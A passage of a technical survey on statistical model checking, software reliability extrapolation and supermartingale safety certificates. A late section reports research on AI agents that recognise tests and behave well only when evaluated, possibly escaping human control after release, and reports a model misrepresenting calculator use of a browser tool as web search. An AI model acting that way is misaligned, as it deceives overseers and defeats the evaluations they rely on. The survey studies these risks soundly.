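When two rows fit, you can use a rough calculation to choose between them. Suppose p_min is 0.01 and successful runs take at most 2,000 steps on average. A horizon of 200,000 steps keeps the truncation error below 0.01. Visit counting with δ = 0.001 takes fewer steps than that for a dead end with one state (757) but more for a trap with a thousand states (at least 757,000).

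With any method, the analyst should also set a maximum run length and count every run that exceeds it as a possible success. If the method is too slow, the interval will then be wide but still correct. This limit does not protect against a wrong value of p_min or a transition missing from the graph.

Very rare goals need a further technique. For a probability near 1/10,000 and an error of at most 0.00001, Okamoto's bound requires about 18 billion runs. *An efficient statistical model checker for nondeterminism and rare events* (Budde, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2020) describes an alternative called importance splitting. The simulator starts extra copies of a run whenever the run gets closer to the goal, then scales the result down to compensate. The mean is still correct, but runs can now have scores other than 0 or 1, so the paper's tool, modes, can provide only the approximate normal interval.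 Splitting also doesn't determine when to end a run that never reaches the goal.

### What tools do with a run that does not end

By default, PRISM cuts each run at 10,000 steps. According to its manual, it reports an error if any run is still undecided at that point. The error message, quoted in the user post *Statistical model checking error* (2016), includes a suggestion to increase the maximum path length. In the slow three-state chain of the first section, about 0.25% of runs are still in the start state after 10,000 steps. Even if PRISM recognised every run that had reached the dead end as decided, a batch of 1,000 runs would trigger the error about 92% of the time. A limit of 30,000 steps would almost always be enough here.

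The error is useful because it stops PRISM from silently counting undecided runs as safe. But users can get rid of it in ways that make the result wrong. They can add a step limit to the property, which changes what is being checked, or repeat the simulation until a batch happens to pass. Suppose 0.4% of runs reach the goal after the simulator's path-length limit and all others end safely before it. A batch of 1,000 runs passes with probability 1.8%, so a user needs about 55 attempts on average. The successful batch gives an upper Clopper-Pearson bound of 0.0037, which is below the true value of 0.004.

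UPPAAL SMC does not let users query unbounded probabilities. UPPAAL's *Syntax of Statistical Queries* requires every probability query to limit the global time, the value of a clock or the number of steps. Similarly, Inria's *Bounded Linear Temporal Logic*, which defines Plasma Lab's property language, requires a bound in steps or time on "eventually", "always" and "until". Both tools thus avoid undecided runs by checking only bounded properties, so users need to report the bound with the result.

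UPPAAL can also plot histograms of when the property became true, but these omit runs that do not satisfy it, according to its *Semantics of the Statistical Queries*. An average time to failure read from such a plot therefore excludes every failure after the time limit.

The simulator modes can check unbounded properties, but only if every run ends with probability 1. According to its 2020 description, modes stores a fixed number of recent states, by default one, and ends a run with a score of 0 if the run returns to a stored state without any random choice in between. The default setting detects a dead-end state that loops back to itself, but not a trap in which the run alternates between two states. Storing two states would detect that trap, but storing more states does not help if the moves inside the trap are random.

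Detecting general traps would require extra information about the model, and the 2020 version did not include this. Budde and colleagues kept the restriction in their later work on sound statistics. They assume that every trap has a single state, which they note is true of most models in the standard benchmark collections. Storing the visited states to find larger traps could take as much memory as storing the whole model, which simulation is meant to avoid.

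### Which tools give sound intervals

Even when every run ends correctly, the tool may compute an unsound interval. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of eleven tools, using the papers that describe them. For five of the tools, including PRISM 4.8.1 and UPPAAL SMC 5.0.0, they also used current versions or documentation.

Eight tools can estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs. Five of them use a sound method, though three of these five use the less efficient Okamoto bound. Ten tools can keep sampling until they reach a requested precision, but only Plasma Lab and SBIP do so soundly, both with Okamoto's bound. Of the other eight, six use the Chow-Robbins rule or a close variant, and two use a rule by Chen that gave correct results in tests but has no complete proof.

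A user can often avoid an unsound statistical method by changing a setting. UPPAAL uses the sound Clopper-Pearson interval if the user fixes the number of runs, and an unsound sequential version otherwise. PRISM's default interval relies on an approximation, but the user can select the "APMC" method, which uses Okamoto's bound.

Confidence intervals for average rewards can be even less reliable. In the first section's example, a 95% interval contained the true mean only about 39% of the time because almost all of the mean came from a reward with probability 1/1,000, which most samples of 500 runs missed.

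Budde and colleagues changed the defaults in version 3.1.273 of modes. For probabilities, the tool now uses the Wilson interval with a continuity correction, which is sound and about as efficient as Clopper-Pearson. If the user requests a precision, modes calculates the number of runs in advance, assuming the worst case, a probability of 1/2. For bounded rewards and a fixed number of runs, it uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which gives a confidence band for the whole distribution of rewards. On 44 benchmark problems, intervals from Hoeffding's inequality were on average 1.72 times as wide as those from this method.

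For unbounded rewards, modes gives only a lower bound on the mean by default. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) describes version 3.1.287, which kept this default but added other measures, such as quantiles. Some of these measures can have useful upper bounds even when the mean does not.

The tool can also test its own intervals. The user supplies the correct answer for a model, and modes repeats the whole analysis many times and counts how often the interval contains that answer. An analyst with a very large model can run this test on a smaller version that can be solved exactly. If the intervals miss the answer too often, the procedure has a fault, but a good result does not guarantee that the same horizon is long enough for the large model.

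### Auditing a reported result

Suppose a supplier has modelled the controller of a large battery and reports: "In 20,000 simulations, the battery overheated 12 times. The probability that it ever overheats is 0.0006 (95% confidence interval 0.0003 to 0.0009)." The customer's limit is 0.001, so the battery seems to pass.

The first warning sign is that the report uses the word "ever" but gives no time horizon and does not say how the other 19,988 runs ended. The auditor asks for the log and finds that the simulator cut runs off at 10,000 steps, when 12 had overheated, 19,400 had apparently shut down for good and 588 were undecided. The supplier scored the undecided runs as 0, which can only make the estimate too low. Counting all of them as failures raises the upper Clopper-Pearson limit to 0.0325. If the supplier had discarded them, the warning sign would have been a denominator of 19,412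 in the report instead of 20,000.

The auditor next asks how the supplier knows that the 19,400 runs had shut down for good. The simulator used visit counting with p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, so it accepted a trap after as few as 757 visits to each state. The supplier calls 0.01 a typical value, but the model's text includes a grid fault with probability 0.0002. A run has an 86% chance of missing an exit this rare in 757 visits. The log therefore doesn't establish that the shutdowns were permanent, and the only sound upper bound it supports is 1.

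This fault also lowers the estimate. An auditor can suspect it when nobody can trace p_min to the model, or when the required number of visits is well below 5,000, which is 1 divided by the smallest probability in the model's text. The modeller can confirm what the text contains, but engineers who know the grid need to judge whether real grid faults are at least as frequent as that probability.

The interval is also a problem, because it extends equally far on both sides of an estimate close to zero, which suggests it was computed with the normal approximation. Okamoto's bound also gives symmetric intervals, but with 20,000 runs they would extend 0.0096 each way, about 28 times as far. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 12 failures has an upper end of 0.00105, so the battery would have missed the customer's limit even if every run had ended correctly.

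To correct the analysis, the auditor sets p_min to 0.0002 and δ to 0.0001, which requires about 49,500 visits to each state of the first candidate trap. The simulator then continues the same runs for up to a million steps. Of the 588 undecided runs, 21 overheat, 565 shut down and 2 remain undecided. Of the 19,400 apparent shutdowns, 300 were only in a standby mode that a grid fault can end, and 5 of these later overheat. The total is now 38 failures and 2 undecided runs.

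The auditor may choose the new run length after seeing the first results, provided the simulator continues the same runs. Apart from errors in trap detection, the number of runs that would eventually overheat is between the number that already have and that number plus the undecided runs. The two Clopper-Pearson limits therefore remain valid at any run length.

The 5% error probability is all assigned to sampling, with 2.5% for each confidence limit. The lower limit for 38 failures is 0.0013 and the upper limit for 40 is 0.0027. The upper limit already accounts for truncation because it counts the two undecided runs as failures. Trap detection adds δ = 0.0001 to the upper limit, so the final interval is 0.0013 to 0.0028, entirely above the customer's limit.

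If the supplier had estimated p_min or the graph from data, part of the 5% error probability would also have to cover errors in that estimate. If several steps each claim the full 95% confidence, the analyst has probably not divided the error probability among them. Three such steps together guarantee only 85%. The auditor should also ask whether the supplier chose the 20,000 runs in advance. An irregular total and an interval just narrower than the requested precision suggest that the tool stopped when the result looked good enough. For a rare failure, this tends to make the estimate too low.

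When many computers share the work, short runs finish first. If the program uses the first 20,000 results to arrive, its sample overrepresents outcomes that take less time, so it overstates early failures and understates late ones. This bias may not show in the counts, but a log in order of arrival with no schedule fixed beforehand is a sign of it. The tool modes avoids the bias by selecting which computer's result to use next before that result arrives.

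The other fault arises when a model leaves some choices open and PRISM makes them at random, with equal probability. PRISM displays a warning, but a report may leave this out. If an operator can pick between a safe procedure and one that causes overheating with probability 0.2, PRISM will estimate 0.1. The true probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, depending on how often the operator picks the dangerous procedure. The auditor can recognise the problem from the model file, which declares a Markov decision process instead of a Markov chain.

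## Extrapolating from tested time to a long deployment

Tests of safety-critical systems often end without a failure. Suppose 1,000 copies of a controller each run for 1,000 hours and none fails. An analyst can use this result to bound the chance that another copy fails within 1,000 hours. Bounding the chance that it fails within 10,000 hours, or ever, requires assumptions that the test cannot check.

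### Failure within the tested time

Let p be the probability that a copy fails in its first 1,000 hours. All N copies survive with probability (1 − p)^N, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this equals 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, the bound is approximately

p ≤ 3/N.

This is the rule of three, which gives 0.003 for 1,000 copies. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the same data has an upper limit of 0.0037, because it reserves half of the 5% error probability for a lower limit. The rule holds however the hazard varies during the 1,000 hours, as long as the runs are independent and test conditions match those in use.

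*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) uses a guarantee of this kind for controllers that a program evolves by trial and error. The program tests each candidate in random scenarios and uses any failures to improve it. When a test finds no failure, the controller gets a certificate that, with confidence at least 1 − δ, it violates its specification with probability at most ε. The certificate allows falls with probability up to ε, and a simulation can only check walks of finite length, so the guarantee is weaker than the paper's claim that its simulated humanoid never falls.

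### Failure within a longer time

No copy ran for more than 1,000 hours, so a claim about 10,000 hours needs an assumption about the hazard after the test. The simplest is that the hazard is a constant h per hour. A copy then survives t hours with probability e^(−ht), and only the total test time T matters, not how the tester divides it among copies. Setting e^(−hT) to 0.05 gives h ≤ 3/T, or 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour for a million hours. The probability of failure within t hours is then at most

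1 − e^(−3t/T).

The upper bound on the probability of failure is about 3% for 10,000 hours of use but almost 100% for ten million. A bound near 100% means that the test has not ruled out a hazard at which failure would be almost certain. The data are also consistent with a hazard of zero, so a high bound does not imply that the system will probably fail. Even when the period of use is only as long as the test, the bound is 95%. Lowering it to 1% requires a total test time about 300 times the period of use.

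### When the hazard is constant

Control software typically repeats a short cycle of reading inputs and computing outputs, often 10 to 100 times per second. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, derive a constant hazard from this. If every cycle fails with the same small probability p, independently of the others, and there are K cycles per hour, the probability of failure within t hours is

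1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt),

so the hazard is Kp per hour. The program itself may be deterministic, because the randomness comes from its inputs.

Successive inputs are rarely independent, since an aircraft's speed hardly changes in a tenth of a second. But the argument also works if we treat longer periods as the trials, provided the system keeps returning to the same starting state. For example, a server might restart every night without keeping any data and face similar traffic each day. Each day is then an independent trial with the same failure probability, even if the hazard varies between morning and evening.

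The hazard can also become nearly constant without such restarts. In a finite Markov chain where failure is rare and a run moves freely among the working states, the starting state usually stops having much effect long before the run fails. The time to failure then has an approximately exponential distribution, as it would under a constant hazard.

The hazard may take longer to settle than the test lasts. Suppose a controller develops a hidden defect with probability 10⁻⁵ per hour, and a defective controller fails with probability 0.001 per hour. The hazard starts at zero and approaches 10⁻⁵ per hour after a few thousand hours. If 10,000 copies run for 100 hours each, there is a 62% chance that none fails. The analyst then reports a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, less than a third of the eventual hazard. If ten copies run for 100,000 hours each, for the same total time, the chance that none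 fails is about one in 20,000.

### What changes the hazard

Mechanical parts wear out, so their hazard rises with age. Butler and Finelli note that software does not physically wear out and that its faults are present from the start. A fault may still take time to appear. For example, a 32-bit counter of milliseconds overflows after 49.7 days, or 1,193 hours. If the controller crashes then, all 1,000 copies pass their 1,000-hour test and would all fail eight days later. The constant-hazard bound on the probability of failure within 10,000 hours is 3%, but the true probability is 1. Testing more copies for 1,000 hours would not reveal this fault, or one that a future calendar date triggers.

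The environment can change too, and even a long test gives no information about situations that cannot arise in it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment is for software and convert a result from one environment to another.

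Updates cause a similar problem because an update may repair one fault and introduce a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini observe that there is no limit to how much a bad repair can reduce reliability, and they see no way to regain confidence except to run the new version for a long time without a failure. If a developer updates the controller every month, each copy runs a given version for at most about 730 hours. The analyst can count hours from earlier versions only by arguing that the changes did not affect safety.

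### Failure at any time

Any constant positive hazard makes eventual failure certain. At a hazard of one in a billion per hour, the chance of failure reaches 50% after about 79,000 years. When the hazard changes over time, the rule from the section on infinite-state models applies, so the probability of ever failing is below 1 only if the hazard has a finite total over all time.

For example, if a system fails with probability 1% in its first year and this probability halves every year, the probability that it ever fails is about 2%. If the probability is instead 1% divided by the number of the year (1%, 0.5%, 0.33% and so on), the yearly values add up to infinity, so the system is certain to fail eventually, although it has an 87% chance of surviving a million years. The two systems have the same hazards in the first two years, and telling them apart in the third would require testing a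 very large number of copies.

The hazard of real software may fall because engineers repair the faults they find. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command-and-control system, the total test time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. If this trend continued forever, the hazard would fall roughly in proportion to 1/√t, which is too slow for the total hazard over unlimited time to be finite.

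They explain the slowdown by the order in which faults appear. Frequent faults show up early and engineers remove them, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of operation. If the number of faults is finite and every repair works, the hazard eventually reaches zero, but a failure-free period cannot show that this has happened.

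### The limits of testing

Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive for one of many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to check such figures by testing. If the failure probability is 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years, but one failure is not enough for a precise estimate.

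The calculation assumes a system that processes ten inputs per second at normal speed. Test time depends on the number of inputs, so testing is feasible for a system that receives few. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can check each input in 0.1 seconds, the expected test time falls to 16 days. Flight control software receives inputs far too often to benefit from this.

They also consider two ways to avoid such long tests, but neither solves the problem. The first is to extrapolate from how much repairs reduce the failure probability. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. By the fitted trend, 23 repairs would be enough to meet the aviation requirement, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

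The second is to run three separately written versions of a program and let them vote. If each version fails with probability 10⁻⁶ per input and the failures are independent, the probability that two versions fail together is about 3 × 10⁻¹². But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than independence would imply. Testing for independence at the required level would take as long as testing the whole system. If joint failures happened once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none.

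Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst starts with a probability distribution for the unknown hazard and updates it with the test results. They choose a starting distribution meant to represent complete ignorance. After T hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is then

T/(T + t).

The system thus has a 50% chance of surviving another period as long as the test. To have even odds of surviving a billion hours, the analyst needs a billion failure-free test hours, unless strong evidence of reliability existed before the test. As t grows, the probability of survival approaches zero, because the starting distribution gives no weight to a hazard of exactly zero.

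*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that one part of the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at its strictest safety level, while another part acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### A prior probability that the system cannot fail

Some software has no dangerous faults. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, therefore give this possibility a positive probability, θ, before testing. Fault-free software never fails, so the probability of failure over any period is at most 1 − θ. If θ is 0.9, the limit is 10% even without testing.

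A failure-free test improves the prediction for a limited future. Suppose a faulty system fails with probability q each time it has to act. It passes a test of n such demands with probability x = (1 − q)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, a system that has passed is faulty with probability

(1 − θ)x / (θ + (1 − θ)x).

A faulty system also fails at least once in the next n demands with probability 1 − x. For θ = 0.9, multiplying the two probabilities gives the risk

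x(1 − x) / (9 + x).

The analyst does not know q and can assume the worst value. The risk is zero if x is 0, because the test exposes every faulty system, and also if x is 1, because a faulty system then never fails. It is highest at x = √90 − 9, or about 0.487, where a fault has roughly even odds of escaping the test. After a failure-free test, the risk over an equally long future is therefore at most about 2.6%.

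The calculation uses a single value of q, although the analyst may consider many values possible. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that this is the cautious choice. For any distribution of q, some single value gives a faulty system the same chance of passing the test and at least as high a chance of later failure.

Over unlimited time, every faulty system with a positive q eventually fails, so the risk equals the probability that a system that passed the test is faulty. For θ = 0.9 this is x/(9 + x), which approaches 10% as x approaches 1. A longer test does not lower this worst case, because q may be too small for even the longer test to detect, as in the proof with two indistinguishable systems.

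The table compares the three approaches after a million failure-free hours. The second column is a 95% confidence bound, while the other two are probabilities that depend on the analyst's beliefs before the test.

| Future period | Constant hazard, 95% bound | Complete ignorance before the test | θ = 0.9, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 3% | 1% | 0.04% |
| 1 million hours | 95% | 50% | 2.6% |
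| 10 million hours | Almost 100% | 91% | 7.3% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 10% |

A distribution for q that only looks pessimistic can be dangerous. Suppose the analyst assumes that, if the system is faulty, every q between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which implies that a faulty system fails on half of its demands on average. Such a system would almost certainly fail the test, so passing looks like strong evidence that the system is not faulty. After 1,000 demands without failure, the calculated risk of a failure in the next 1,000 is about 0.006%, almost 500 times lower than the worst case. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against this kind of prior for that reason.

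The low figures in the last column depend on θ, which needs its own evidence. One source is the record of earlier products from the same development process. Littlewood and Strigini show that if nothing else is known and all n earlier products have succeeded, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A θ of 0.9 would thus require a record of eight products, all fault-free and similar enough to the new one. A mathematical proof that the program is correct can also support a high θ, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its environment, which may not match reality.

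Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that nobody can be certain the earlier products were fault-free, since they may have had faults that never appeared. They suggest replacing "cannot fail" with "fails with a tiny probability", which is enough for most practical purposes. A probability of 10⁻⁹ per demand adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the risk over a million demands. But this change removes the bound for unlimited time, because even such a system is certain to fail eventually.

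A high θ alone may not satisfy a regulator either. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine aircraft software that has a 90% chance of being fault-free but, if it does have faults, fails on 1% of flights. They expect most people would find this unacceptable, so the developer would also need test evidence that any remaining faults rarely cause failures. A single failure in operation reduces the probability that the system is fault-free to zero.

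*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposes an experimental check of the theory that certification justifies confidence that software is free of faults. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will operate without failure in the future, for collections of prior distributions.

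### Forecasting rare behaviour of language models

Developers of language models face the same problem, because a model tested on thousands of prompts may answer billions in deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how risky the riskiest prompts will be in a deployment much larger than the test. For each test prompt, they measure the probability that the model's response shows a given harmful behaviour. This probability is useful even if it is as low as one in a million and no harmful response appears.

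They then extrapolate from the ten riskiest test prompts. They assume that, among the riskiest prompts, the negative logarithm of this probability shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The negative logarithm has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Two more tenfold increases reduce it to about 1.8, so the riskiest prompt in 100,000 should have a probability of about 1.7%.

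In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of the forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% were that close, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and did not study what happens when users change their behaviour.

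Even if the distribution stays the same, a small test may miss a rare and dangerous kind of prompt. If one prompt in a hundred million is of this kind, a test with a million prompts will probably include none, while a deployment with ten billion will include about a hundred. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast can then be far too low. For real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest probability of a response starting with an offensive word for all eleven models they tested. They propose training the models themselves to make the forecast more accurate, which reduced its squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings.

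Other methods make rare failures easier to observe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to responses to a single prompt. It samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights the results, and can estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) searches for prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive responses, moving in stages towards more extreme cases and tracking their probability. An estimate can take as few as 200 evaluations, but it applies to an artificial distribution of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues state that it does not show how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

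Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had a new OpenAI model write the next response in conversations with an earlier model. They used these responses to predict the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared the predictions with the rates observed after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The model used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search in 35.2 of every 100,000 cases, and the forecast was 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments rather than to changes in what users asked.

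The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. All these forecasts are also for a limited number of prompts, so they do not bound the chance that a harmful response ever occurs.

### Agents that can recognise a test

An agent that plans far ahead may have a reason to behave well during a test and differently afterwards. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Michael Cohen and colleagues argue that safety tests of sufficiently capable long-term planners are likely to be either dangerous or uninformative. If the agent can tell that it is being tested, good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will act later. If the test gives it a real opportunity to escape human control, the test may cause a disaster. They therefore propose barring developers from building such agents.

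The Bayesian calculation shows why this is worse than an ordinary rare fault. The 2.6% figure assumes that a faulty system has the same failure probability in the test and in use. Suppose instead that an agent has a 0.9 probability of being safe, and that an unsafe agent would pass every test and then cause a catastrophe soon after release. Safe and unsafe agents would both always pass, so passing doesn't change the probability that the agent is safe. The risk of catastrophe is still 10%, even over a short deployment.

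OpenAI's results partly answer this objection, because they suggest that tests can be made hard to recognise. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled as tests 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of simulated ones and almost 100% of those from traditional evaluations. For coding agents, OpenAI used another language model to imitate the responses of software tools. When that model had access to the original code and records of earlier tool use, a model trying to tell simulated from real sessions did little better than chance.

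This weakens the argument in situations that already occur in ordinary use. But a replay of past conversations contains only opportunities that earlier models had. A long-term planner might wait for an opportunity that arises only after release, such as control over a system that no earlier model could access.

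## Certificates that bound failure over unlimited time

An analyst who knows how a system moves from one step to the next may be able to use that knowledge, without observing any long runs, to bound the chance that the system ever fails. The method gives every state a danger score. If the average score after one step is never higher than the current score, a run that starts with a low score will probably never reach a high one, however long it continues.

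### From one step to unlimited time

A supermartingale certificate is a score V that is never negative, is at least 1 in every bad state, and, from every other state, does not increase on average over the next step. The chance of ever reaching a bad state from the initial state x₀ is then at most V(x₀).

To prove this, we freeze each run when it first reaches a bad state. The average of V over the runs starts at V(x₀) and no step can raise it, so it is still at most V(x₀) after n steps. At that point, V is at least 1 on the runs that have failed and at least 0 on the others, so its average is at least the probability of failure within n steps. That probability is therefore at most V(x₀). This bound doesn't depend on n, so it also holds for unlimited time. A quantity that never rises on average is called a supermartingale, and this bound is a form of Ville's inequality.

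The function V(n) = 2^(−n) from the section on probabilistic programs is a certificate for the gambler's walk, which steps up with probability 2/3 and otherwise down. The bad state is 0, where V equals 1, and the average of V after one step from position n is

(2/3) × 2^(−(n+1)) + (1/3) × 2^(−(n−1)) = 2^(−n).

From position 10, the chance of ever reaching 0 is therefore at most 1/1,024, or just under 0.1%. Finite runs alone could not establish this bound, however many there were, because the walk might behave differently at positions that none of them reached.

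The exact probability of ever failing, as a function of the state, is always a certificate, but it is usually too hard to compute. Any larger function that meets the conditions is also a certificate. This flexibility also helps when the analyst does not know the transition probabilities exactly. For example, V(n) = (2/3)^n is a certificate for every walk that steps up with probability at least 0.6. It bounds the probability of ever failing from position 10 at 1.7%.

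### Searching for a polynomial

Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas (2007), in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, showed how a computer can find such functions, which they call barrier certificates, for systems that move continuously. The computer searches for a polynomial V and requires certain expressions, such as V itself and its average rate of decrease, to be sums of squares. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the conditions hold at every point of the region. Under these conditions, the computer makes V(x₀) as small as it can. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, gives the proofs and examples in more detail.

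One of Prajna's examples behaves like a damped spring under random pushes. It starts near position −2, almost at rest, and fails if its velocity reaches 2.25. With weak pushes, the best polynomial of degree 4 bounds the probability of failure by 0.824. Degree 6 lowers the bound to 0.450, degree 8 to 0.257 and degree 10 to 0.157, but each increase makes the search for a polynomial take more computation. With pushes five times as strong, even degree 10 gives a bound of 0.771.

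These bounds have no time limit, but the analysis ends each run when the spring gets close to its resting point or leaves a fixed region. If the random pushes went on forever, they would eventually drive the velocity past 2.25 with probability 1, so no certificate could give a bound below 1. In *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2018) argue more generally that the supermartingale condition requires a stable system whose noise vanishes at its resting point, so they work with finite horizons.

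### Neural networks as certificates

Polynomials are a poor fit for many systems controlled by neural networks. In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) trained a second network, V, to serve as the certificate. V must fall by at least some ε > 0 on average at every step outside a target region. Since V cannot become negative, the system reaches the target with probability 1, after at most V(x₀)/ε steps on average. They assume that the system cannot leave the target again.

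Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, added bad states, which the system must avoid. If the certificate V is at least 1 in every bad state and at most 1 − p at the start, the system reaches the target without first entering a bad state with probability at least p. One program trains the controller and the certificate, and another tries to verify them. If verification fails, the second program returns the states where the condition does not hold, and training continues with those states.

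The second program checks the condition only at the points of a grid, because it cannot check infinitely many states separately. It uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change between nearby points. If the condition can worsen by at most K per unit of distance, and no state is more than τ from a grid point, the program requires V to fall by more than Kτ on average at each grid point. This margin ensures that the condition also holds between grid points. With K = 50 and τ = 0.001, V must fall by more than 0.05. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 1,000 points per variable, two variables need a million points and six need 10¹⁸.

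Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three simulated control tasks, with a limit of three hours per attempt. The highest probabilities they could verify were 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for balancing an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for steering around two obstacles. With poorly trained controllers, the program found no certificates when the controllers were kept fixed, but found them for two of the three tasks when it could retrain the controllers. The guarantee ends when the system reaches the target, so it covers unlimited operation only if the system then stops or stays there safely.

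Higher probabilities are harder to verify because V must rise more steeply between the initial states and the bad ones. In the scaling Žikelić and colleagues use, V is at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − p) in the bad states. For p = 99.9999%, it must rise from 1 to a million, which requires an extremely fine grid. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the network to represent the logarithm of V, which has to rise only from 0 to 13.8. Together with better estimates of the Lipschitz constants, this let them verify probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

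Other methods replace the grid with a different kind of proof. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) trains the certificate on sample points and then uses an automated logic solver to check every state. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) covers systems that move in continuous time and calculates bounds for whole intervals of states. Both use samples to find the certificate but not to prove that it is valid. For the proof, the analyst must know the equations of motion and the distribution of the noise.

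### Checking the condition with samples

When the noise distribution is unknown, the analyst may have to check the one-step condition from data. For the walk, if 667 of 1,000 observed steps go up, the lower Clopper-Pearson limit for the probability of an upward step is 0.637. This is above 0.6, so (2/3)^n is a valid certificate with at least 97.5% confidence. With the same confidence, the chance of ever reaching 0 from position 10 is at most 1.7%. Both conclusions assume that the steps are independent and that their probabilities are the same at every position.

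For most systems the probabilities depend on the state, so the analyst also has to generalise to states without data. One way is to use Lipschitz constants. Another is the scenario approach, in which a program picks a certificate that meets the condition for every sampled case, and a theorem bounds how often new cases will violate that condition. The theorem requires the samples to be drawn independently from the same distribution as the new cases.

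*Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) compares a scenario-type method with an earlier one based on Lipschitz constants. On a model of an electric motor with two state variables, the earlier method needed 257,149 samples and 748.5 seconds to find a certificate with 99% confidence. The newer method reached the same confidence with 1,000 samples in 0.9 seconds, but its guarantee allows a 1% risk of a violation. In another comparison, the earlier method could guarantee a confidence of only 10⁻³⁰ even with 10¹⁹ samples.

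Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, point out two weaknesses in earlier sample-based certificates for stochastic systems. These methods require the analyst to know quantities such as Lipschitz constants in advance. Several also use Chebyshev's inequality to bound the sampling error, but the inequality applies to a function chosen before seeing the data. A program that searches for a certificate tends to pick one that happens to look good on its samples, so applying the inequality to that certificate needs further justification.

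### The effect of a small error per step

Sampling usually shows only that V rises by at most some small amount c per step on average. If we repeat the proof with this slack, the average of V after T steps can be as high as V(x₀) + cT, so

P(failure within T steps) ≤ V(x₀) + cT.

For V(x₀) = 0.001 and c = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 0.002 for 1,000 steps and 0.101 for 100,000. It reaches 1 at about a million steps and is useless from then on.

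A better proof would not remove this problem. Suppose a machine fails with probability c > 0 at every step, and V is 0 while it works and 1 once it has failed. V starts at 0 and rises by at most c per step on average, yet the machine is certain to fail eventually.

Reducing the slack c takes many samples. If V lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.5 million samples at a single state to limit the average of V after the next step to within 0.001 at 95% confidence. With a slack of 0.001, the bound reaches 1 within 1,000 steps. To keep the bound below 1 for a thousand times as many steps, the slack must be a thousand times smaller, which requires a million times as many samples.

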